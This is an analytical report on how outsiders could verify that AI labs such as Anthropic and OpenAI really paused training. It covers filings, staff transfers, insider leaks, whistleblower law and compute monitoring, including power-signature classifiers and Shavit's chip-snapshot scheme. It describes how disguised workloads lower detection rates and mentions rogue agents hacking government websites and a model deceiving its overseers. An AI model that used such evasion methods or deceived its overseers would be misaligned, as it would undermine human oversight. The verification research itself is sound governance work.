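| Securities filing | IPO investors can sue without proving intent; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act |
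| Report to a federal regulator | Knowingly lying about a material fact is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, even if nobody lost money |

A post can still be expensive for a company and its executives. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over a post claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. A jury later found him not liable in a shareholder suit, which suggests these cases are hard to win.

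The order of the last two is debatable, since lawsuits over a filing could cost a company far more money. The report to a regulator comes last because a lab can be penalized for a false one even if investors lost nothing, so the penalty also deters a lab from inventing a pause. The public rarely sees such reports. When OpenAI told the White House in August that it was holding back Astra, outsiders learned of it from an anonymous official.

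A statement can also rank high in this ranking without being informative. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its filing to risk factors. Lawyers include almost anything in such a section, because leaving something out is riskier than adding a paragraph. The press accounts of the filing don't name the delayed model or give a date, whereas the essay at least named two months.

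The most useful test is whether a lab repeats a specific claim in a document where a false statement would have worse consequences for it. Anthropic's first annual report should appear in early 2027 if its financial year follows the calendar. If the company repeats its account of the November delay there, with the original date, the actual start and the reason, the claim will deserve more weight than it does now. If the report omits the delay or reduces it to a general remark about pacing, investors should ask why.

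### Publicity and the share price

Many critics think the labs' talk of pausing is a form of advertising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". It also notes that Anthropic published its June call for a way to pause AI three days after filing confidentially for its IPO, and that the figures it used to show the danger also showed investors how capable its models were. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code.

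Tech Trenches extends this argument through the year. Amodei's September essay came 10 days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and the November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The author concedes that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

The timing is weak evidence because Anthropic had so many other major events close together. Between the two essays it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, published its filing on 26 October, released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within 11 days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would probably have looked suspicious too.

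The rise in the share price on 30 November is also hard to interpret. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and closed 15.9% higher. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this passage attracted attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Some investors may therefore have bought Anthropic's shares because of what the essay implied about Claude's abilities, whatever they thought of the delay.

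Still, the criticism is reasonable as a warning. A lab that benefits from appearing cautious has a motive to exaggerate how long a delay is and how voluntary it was, the two points on which outsiders most depend on its word. OpenAI had a different motive in September, when it announced its halt hours after disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites, because a halt makes a bad disclosure look better. But a company that stops work for selfish reasons has still stopped it, so a motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for more evidence about a pause's length and cause, not evidence that the pause was false.

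### Promises to pause

Labs also promise to pause in the future if a certain condition is met. Outsiders can only examine the condition and ask who would decide that it had been met, because there is no stopped work to look for yet.

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Fudan University's analysis, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one, and wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop together, with effective verification. The trigger would therefore be an agreement that included Chinese companies, plus a means of checking it. No independent body could do that checking at the time. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

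Anthropic's delay in November, which did not depend on any rival, went further than the pledge required. OpenAI also departed from its stated position. In June it argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", but the next month it unilaterally halted RL training.

The labs' safety frameworks contain more formal triggers for a pause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly.

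Astra came close to testing this clause. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security, but it let some of the model's training continue under its new security standards. OpenAI itself was judging whether this complied with the clause, and it could plausibly argue that a model that "may" be Critical has not triggered the clause, or that the new standards were the safeguards the clause required.

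Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 version committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. A February 2026 revision replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic itself judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is especially easy to deny, because leading US labs are so often close together that the company could nearly always say it had no clear lead.

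SB 53 gives these clauses some legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the developer can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anyone judging whether a lab kept such a promise should therefore use the version in force when the trigger occurred, and check whether the lab changed it soon afterwards.

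OpenAI has also made a broader pledge outside its framework. It wrote that if proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it would respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" work it could not sufficiently safeguard. It cited its July halt as an example. The pledge has no threshold, and OpenAI could respond "appropriately" with something milder than stopping.

The most precise trigger at either lab is an OpenAI operating rule, described by Help Net Security. When the company's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An inspector could use timestamps to check whether they complied. The rule seems not to have worked in its first publicly known test. On 20 September staff took about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert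 to stop the run, and Business Standard reports that there was confusion about whether they should have stopped it.

Amodei's own promise is at the other extreme. He wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is a change of mind among Anthropic's leaders. They could keep believing that safe AI is possible despite nearly any evidence, even proof that every current model is dangerous, because someone might still find a better method. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to build AI while setting an example for others. If so, Anthropic's leaders have an unusually strong reason not to change their minds.

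Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan after the summer halts that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic could make Amodei's promise more predictable by listing findings that would count against safe development, such as a model that repeatedly deceives its overseers despite the company's best attempts to correct it. It could also name someone outside its management to decide whether such a finding had been made.

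## Looking for changes in staff and hearing from insiders

A lab can announce a pause without stopping any research. If it does stop a large part of its research, many of its employees have to do other work, and some of them may talk about it.

### What a halt does to people's work

During a long training pause, pretraining and RL teams have little to do except prepare the next runs, so a sensible lab would lend many of their members to other teams. Managers would rewrite the quarter's goals, since teams couldn't meet targets that depend on training a new model. In a research pause, the people who test ideas on small models would need new work too. A release hold changes none of this, and a run delay changes it only for the people assigned to that run.

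| Change inside the lab | Halt that should cause it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and RL staff move to other teams | A training or research pause of more than a few weeks | What the lab announces, and some updated profiles on sites such as LinkedIn |
| The lab stops advertising jobs on those teams | A research pause of several months | The advertisements, but not jobs filled privately |
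| Managers change the goals | Any training or research pause | Nothing, unless a memo leaks |
| Nobody is on call to watch training runs | A training pause, from the first day | Nothing, unless an employee describes it |
| Agents stop doing capabilities work | A research pause, from the first day | At best, company-wide totals published later |

Job advertisements are the easiest of these signs to check, but they are easy to misread. Recruiting a researcher often takes months, so a lab that stops for six weeks has good reason to keep advertising for people who would start after it resumes. Many advertisements are also too general to show which team is hiring. A drop in advertisements would be stronger evidence of a pause if it lasted several months and affected pretraining and RL but not security. To notice a drop, somebody has to save copies of the careers pages before the pause begins.

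News of a lab's changed priorities sometimes leaks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, Altman reportedly declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3, pausing side projects and reassigning teams to speed up development. The news was public within days. An order to stop capabilities research would disrupt more people's work, so it would probably leak at least as fast.

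### The transfers at Anthropic

Anthropic has announced two rounds of transfers. In the first, which began in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product engineers build features for customers, so moving them would have delayed products much more than training. Anthropic also moved some researchers out of pretraining and RL, which matters more for a pause, but it didn't say how many. The moves were temporary, and most teams had met the criteria for returning by early summer. Anthropic didn't tell the public until 31 August, when most of the people involved were probably back in their old jobs.

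The second round affected the teams that a pause should affect. By 30 November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference. Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leads. According to Mynavi News, the completed moves took place over the preceding few months, so some of those employees probably left their teams well before the postponed run was due to start.

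These numbers are small next to Anthropic's growth. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) gives a figure of 5,300 by 30 September, taken from the company's IPO filing. Anthropic therefore added about 11 people a day. If "dozens" means about 50, the second round comes to roughly 150 people, which is just under 3% of the September total and about two weeks of growth at that rate.

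That percentage makes the transfers look smaller than they are, because the total includes salespeople, lawyers and all other staff. The right comparison is with the number of people in pretraining, RL and inference, which Anthropic has not published. If those teams had 600 people, 150 transfers would be a quarter of their staff, and if they had 1,500, a tenth. New employees also can't immediately replace senior leads.

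A staff transfer is better evidence than a statement because the lab gives up skilled work it could have used elsewhere. It shows that priorities have changed, but not that any particular work has stopped, since the lab can hire replacements or the remaining staff can continue with help from AI agents. If a training run is late for other reasons, the lab also gives up very little by lending out people who would have been waiting for a cluster. Some security work also directly serves the next run. Anthropic needs its new restricted clusters to train its most sensitive models, so the engineers who build them are partly preparing for the run that the company postponed.

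To judge a transfer, an outsider would want to know how many people the teams that lost staff had before and after, counting new hires, and when the transferred staff may return. OpenAI has published similar data, but only for the teams doing safety work. Its safety and alignment researchers logged 77% more workweeks in September than in January, partly because of new hires and partly because existing researchers changed focus, and OpenAI says growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. But OpenAI was growing quickly (in March it reportedly planned to go from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year), so its capabilities teams could also have grown over the same months.

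### Why headcount has become a weaker sign

A few years ago, a lab that moved half of a research team to other work would have lost about half of that team's output. That is no longer a safe assumption, because AI agents now do so much of the work.

Anthropic's own accounts show how quickly the number of engineers on a team has become a much poorer guide to how much code the team produces. According to Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude usage inside the company, valued at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock, in April 2026. Usage measured this way grew more than 250-fold between January and September, which is about the same as doubling every month. List prices overstate what the usage costs Anthropic, and some of the usage is by sales and operations staff, but Claude was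 writing over 90% of the company's code by September.

At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that is roughly right, moving a quarter of a team to safety work slows the team less than turning off its agents. The question was hypothetical, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the September halt, which took away researchers' best agents, may have been more disruptive than any staff transfer either company has announced.

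Some staff are harder to replace than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference code. A big run can therefore continue with very few people watching it, but experienced inference engineers, some of whom Anthropic has moved, are harder to do without. People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. The senior leads on Anthropic's list may therefore matter more than the other hundred people combined.

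In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track several measures that would help detect a pause: researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, how compute is split between uses, and the capital share, which is the part of research spending that doesn't go to people. Outsiders can estimate headcount from public sources. Data on how researchers spend their time takes more effort to collect but is more useful for checking a pause, because someone listed on the pretraining team could spend the whole pause on security, and someone listed on the security team could spend it on pretraining.

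Each research team's use of AI is also worth tracking. In a research pause, AI agents' work for capabilities teams should fall to almost nothing on the first day, whatever happens to headcount. Hours of agent time would be a better unit than dollars because prices change with each model. The lab would have to report safety teams' use separately.

OpenAI probably already has the data to test its September halt this way. The median researcher's use rose 62% from September to October, and part of that rise may be a rebound from the halt. Checking this would require daily rather than monthly figures, to show whether use dropped when the company said it did and recovered on 1 October.

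### How many people would have to keep quiet

Employees know things that outsiders can't learn from announcements or headcount, but how many would know that a lab's claim was false depends on the kind of pause. If a lab claimed to have paused research but kept working, hundreds of people would know because they would be doing the work, whereas very few might know if it misdescribed a delay to a training run.

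A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of N people who know about a deception has a probability p of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. Then:

probability that nobody reveals it in a month = (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that any one person who knows the secret leaks it in a given month, is 0.5% and 500 people know, the secret has about an 8% chance of lasting one month and less than a 0.1% chance of lasting three. If 15 people know, the chances are 93% and 80%. The value of p is a guess, and real employees influence each other, so a loyal workforce could keep a secret for longer than the formula suggests. But the gap between the two cases is large enough to remain under most changes to the assumptions. Several months without a leak would therefore be good evidence that a claimed research pause is real, but almost no evidence that a claimed run delay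 is.

Employees would be much more likely to expose Anthropic if it secretly began its postponed run than if its planned November start had never been realistic. Many people would notice a frontier pretraining run under way, including those who operate the cluster, supply the data and watch for failures. Far fewer would know whether the company could really have started in November.

Better security is a sensible defence against theft, but it will reduce the number of employees who know what a lab is running. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to train and run on clusters that few employees can access, and it plans to move more research into similar environments.

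### What insiders disclosed in 2026

The people who resigned publicly in 2026 mostly talked about values and danger. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February and wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

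These are serious accusations from people in a position to know the culture. They are of little use for checking a halt, because in the press accounts neither man named a training run or gave a date. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared Coxon's warning with the September essay by Amodei, his employer's CEO, and found that they agreed on nearly everything except what to do.

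Anonymous sources have been more specific. The 2024 reports about delayed models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named models and described test results, and the "code red" story described which work had stopped. But anonymous accounts can conflict, as they did over Claude 3.5 Opus. An outsider should ask whether sources saw what they describe, and whether two reports rely on the same person.

Some employees comment under their own names or well-known pseudonyms. After the summer halts, Roon, an X account that many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The writer evidently took the halts to be real, which mildly supports OpenAI's account, though agreeing with an employer in public carries little risk. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* also carries little risk,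 since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

None of the coverage cited here quotes an employee who disputes either lab's account of its halts. This is some evidence for OpenAI's account of its September halt, because so many researchers would have noticed if their best agents had kept working. It is very little evidence for Anthropic's account of its run delay.

### Legal protection for employees who speak

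An employee who knew that a pause was false would have some legal protection, but mostly for telling the government, not the public.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A report that a developer falsely claimed to have paused for safety should qualify. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude a pretraining engineer who knows whether a training run has started. That engineer would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a supervisor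 but, like SB 53, doesn't cover reports to journalists.

Federal protection comes mainly from securities law. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees who report suspected fraud against investors to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The SEC also forbids companies, listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it, and it can pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in a large case. These rules are more useful for reporting a hidden delay than an invented one, for the same reason that investors would struggle to sue over the latter. A separate federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

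People in the European Union who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. EU rules go further than American ones by sometimes protecting people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. But the AI Act doesn't require a lab to describe a voluntary pause truthfully in a blog post, and both companies do most of their research in the United States.

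Employees can also complain internally. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describes an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A misleading essay about a training date might not violate that policy, and even if it did, the complaint would go to the company that published it.

### Contracts and shares

Confidentiality agreements cover most of what an outsider would want to know, such as the date of a training run or the size of a team. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. It dropped the practice in 2024 after the press exposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, was among those who had refused to sign.

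Employees who hold shares in their company may keep quiet even if no contract requires it. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in its most recent reported quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). On 30 June, outstanding employee options were worth about $98 billion more than they would cost to exercise. That averages roughly $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 employees, although the options are surely distributed very unevenly and former employees hold some of them.

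Many holders can't sell most of their shares yet. IBTimes UK reports that eligible employees could transfer up to 10% from the first day of trading and a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The postponed run is due to start in January, before those results are likely to appear. Anyone who exposed a false delay in the meantime would risk lowering the price of shares they still had to hold. But some employees are already rich enough not to care. Anthropic arranged for current and former employees and other shareholders to sell about $4.66 billion of shares in April.

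Either lab could make its employees' silence more informative by giving them written permission to contradict its public statements about a halt. The permission could cover only the dates and the kinds of work that stopped, so it would not expose technical secrets. An employee who used it should say which team they were on and what they did before and during the halt. A pretraining engineer who spent December fixing security flaws would be a useful witness, unlike a salesperson who had heard that training was on hold.

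## Measuring compute use

A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips use electricity and give off heat, and logs and bills record their use, whether or not the lab's employees disclose it. Outsiders can see a little of this evidence, but the lab holds the records that would show whether a particular run has stopped.

### How much a large run uses

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is:

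training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run actually achieves. As an illustration, take a run on 100,000 H100 chips that lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

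This run would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations after about 29 days. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centres, most frontier runs probably use 8-bit precision. This nearly doubles an H100's peak speed.

If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network equipment and cooling, the run uses 140 MW, or 7% of the power of a lab with a 2 GW fleet. The fleet size is illustrative, but 1.4 kW is about right for an H100. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW, or 1.05 kW per chip, below its rated 10.2 kW. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowances for other equipment and cooling gives 1.4 to 1.7 kW per chip.

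Estimates for newer sites are similar. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts that site at 237 MW and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November, puts that site at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

Future runs may be far bigger than the one in the example. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100s if trends held. At the Omaha ratio, those chips would need about 3 GW.

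A lab that postpones the 140 MW run has a strong incentive to use its chips for other work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how AI affects power systems, finds that training and inference need comparable amounts of power. If all 100,000 chips switch to serving customers, the fleet still draws about 2 GW. Leaving them idle would lower the total by only 5% to 6%, because idle chips would still draw perhaps 20% to 25% of full power.

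### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. Large AI sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert that into the power available to the computers:

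IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips is then roughly the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment.

In theory, the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another estimate, they fell between 77% and 118% of that estimate, but the group had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 2 GW means roughly 1.4 to 2.8 GW. Some errors have been larger. The group once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

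As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, compiled mostly from public sources, covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. But capacity doesn't change when a lab stops a training run, since the buildings and fans remain. Outsiders also often don't know which lab is using a site. For example, the Omaha entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

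Satellite images are much better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

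That kind of check could help establish when a delayed run would otherwise have started. If images showed that the data centre meant for the run was still half built, the run could not have started on time anyway. A finished building would be weaker evidence that the run could have started, because the chips inside might not have been working. Both checks require knowing which site the lab had planned to use, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named sites when announcing its halts.

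Thermal images come closer to showing activity. SatVu (2025), which sells them, published one of a large bitcoin-mining site in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres. A SatVu employee told Payload, a space-industry news outlet, that such images can show when a data centre's cooling comes on or when a substation starts to emit heat. They might therefore reveal that a lab had switched off a whole site, but they can't distinguish a site training a model from one serving customers, because both are hot.

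Chip purchases and cloud contracts are even less direct evidence, because they show how much computing a lab could do, and a lab usually pays for reserved chips whether it trains on them or not. Purchases continue through a short halt because companies order chips long before they use them. A lab that gave up a reserved cluster for several months would provide good evidence of a halt if the cloud company rented the cluster to someone else, since the lab could not simply take the chips back.

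### Logs, bills and chip-hours

Inside a lab, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Its log normally records who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended. A large cluster runs too many jobs for anyone to examine each one. One public dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab, described in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, covers 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, or nearly 5,000 a day. But sorting the log by number of chips would put a 100,000-chip job at the top.

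An inspector also has to check that the list is complete. A 2 GW fleet of chips that draw 1.4 kW each has about 1.43 million chips, which provide 1.44 billion chip-hours in six weeks. The run in the example would use about 100 million chip-hours. If the inspector can trace all but 20 million chip-hours to jobs that were allowed to continue, the remainder is too small for the run to have continued at full scale.

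*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the measurement of compute use "compute accounting" and divides it into two tasks. Inspectors check that a lab's declared uses are genuine, and that the lab has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Power meters help at known sites by giving an independent estimate of how much work the chips did. Satellite images can help in the search for hidden sites, but the paper treats them only as a supplement.

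If a lab rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices give a partial check on the lab's scheduler logs. The two should match, and the lab can't easily alter another company's records. However, some cloud companies are also large investors in the labs, so they are not entirely neutral. Invoices also usually show how many chips a customer had and for how long, but not what the chips did.

The scheduler log has a similar weakness, because the lab chooses the job names. A job called "data quality test" could be almost anything, so inspectors would need to see the code for at least a sample of jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a cryptographically signed record of a lab's code that inspectors could examine later. Scher expects labs to accept such a record more readily than full-time auditors, but considers it weaker evidence.

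### Telling training from other work

If inspectors don't trust the job names, they can try to work out from physical measurements what the chips are doing. To serve a customer, a model only has to produce an output from the input. In training, chips also calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the output, and then update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together and exchange results between rounds, so power and network traffic rise and fall in a regular pattern, typically about once a second.

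In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and caught at least 99.6% of training jobs that used several chips. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

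The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. In the example fleet, with 1.3 million chips not working on the big run, that would be around 40,000 false alarms at any moment. An inspector would have to look for large groups of chips flagged together, which is how a frontier run should appear. The readings also come through software the lab controls, so they would need hardware protection before anyone could rely on them to catch a dishonest lab.

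An external sensor avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. The weight update was especially easy to recognise. Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%, and most disguises still failed. Inspectors would need physical access to use this method, and it is untested beyond a single chip.

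A pause could call for a simpler test. If a lab declares that a cluster is only serving customers, an inspector can record what that work looks like and flag anything different, without needing examples of every forbidden job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this approach on one chip running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

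The result depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that failure, but some faulty recordings made the monitor miss training without raising an alarm. Running a known training job as a test exposes only some of these faults. The method therefore suits a cluster that only serves customers. It would be much harder to use on a research cluster, where staff run new kinds of permitted jobs every day.

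Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single power meter for a whole site could detect a large training run. Their method looks for the run's regular rhythm in the power data and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no large run. At that rate, a continuously monitored site would produce about three false alarms a day, so an inspector should look for a pattern that lasts. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

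These numbers are encouraging for such a simple instrument, but they come from simulated power data in which the main job used 90% of the site's AI computing power. A run that shared a site with many other large jobs could be harder to find. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

Network traffic should show the same rhythm. Training large models also needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the lab's declared work. They consider this a promising layer of verification, but say it still needs substantial research and engineering.

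Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would only partly show whether a developer had paused. A run delay still allows plenty of training, and much of the work forbidden in a research pause is inference, such as agents writing and running experiments. RL mixes the two, since a model attempts tasks before its weights are updated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge. Scher likewise thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be difficult to enforce by classifying what chips do.

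### Shavit's scheme for checking training records

To find out which model a chip was training, an inspector needs records that the lab can't rewrite afterwards. The best-known design comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs without seeing a company's data or models. His scheme works as follows:

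1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly stops it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also computes a hash of the copy, and stores the hash where the lab can't change it.
2. For every training run, the lab keeps a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these at first.
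3. The inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the lab has to produce the transcript of the job that led to it. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat a few short segments of training, starting from one saved copy and checking that they arrive close to the next.
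5. The inspectors check whether the training in the transcript broke a rule, for example by using too many operations.
6. Governments track chips from the factory to their owners, so that a lab can't train on chips missing from the register.

Inspectors can save compute by repeating only a few segments of a training run. The lab doesn't know in advance which segments they will choose, so it has to keep an accurate record of all of them. Small hardware errors accumulate, so the repeated results can't match the record exactly, and the inspectors need to allow for small differences.

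Shavit also worked out how many chips to inspect. If the inspections cover the same period as the run, his formula simplifies to:

s ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here, s is the number of chips inspected, p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the lab's chips that the run uses, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the length of the period in days. The term 1 − e^(−fT) is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot.

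In the example fleet, q is 0.07. With Shavit's figures of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, inspecting 34 of the 1.43 million chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run, and inspecting 67 gives a 99% chance. An eight-chip experiment of the same length would require inspecting about 430,000 chips.

For a pause, the inspectors would look for any snapshot from work that should have stopped, so they would not need a size limit. The lab would have to match every sampled snapshot to an existing model in use or to a permitted job. No lab has offered this much, and in 2023 several parts of the scheme didn't exist. Researchers had found ways to fake the training records used in earlier versions of the idea, and many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also noted that a lab has less room to fake a transcript if it commits to its training data in advance,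 but that this is difficult in RL, where the model generates much of the data during training. This is a serious gap because much recent progress has come from RL.

### What researchers have added since

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the most complete test of signed training records so far. The software adds a signed record of each training step to a chain, so that changing one record would invalidate those after it. Each record includes short fingerprints of the model and the data, and the system repeats randomly chosen steps to check their records. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

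The two researchers built the system so that scientists could trust one another's claims about training data, and they tested it on models far smaller than a frontier lab's. The system also assumes that the trainer can't break into the part of the software that signs the records. The bigger limitation for verifying a pause is that a record proves only how one model was trained. The lab could have trained another model on other chips without recording it, so records have to be combined with an account of all the lab's chips.

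*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to add up the compute used across separate jobs. A processor attached to each chip would issue a receipt for every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Inspectors could then total the receipts for a model, going back to its random initial weights. This would stop a lab from staying under a limit by splitting a large run into several small ones.

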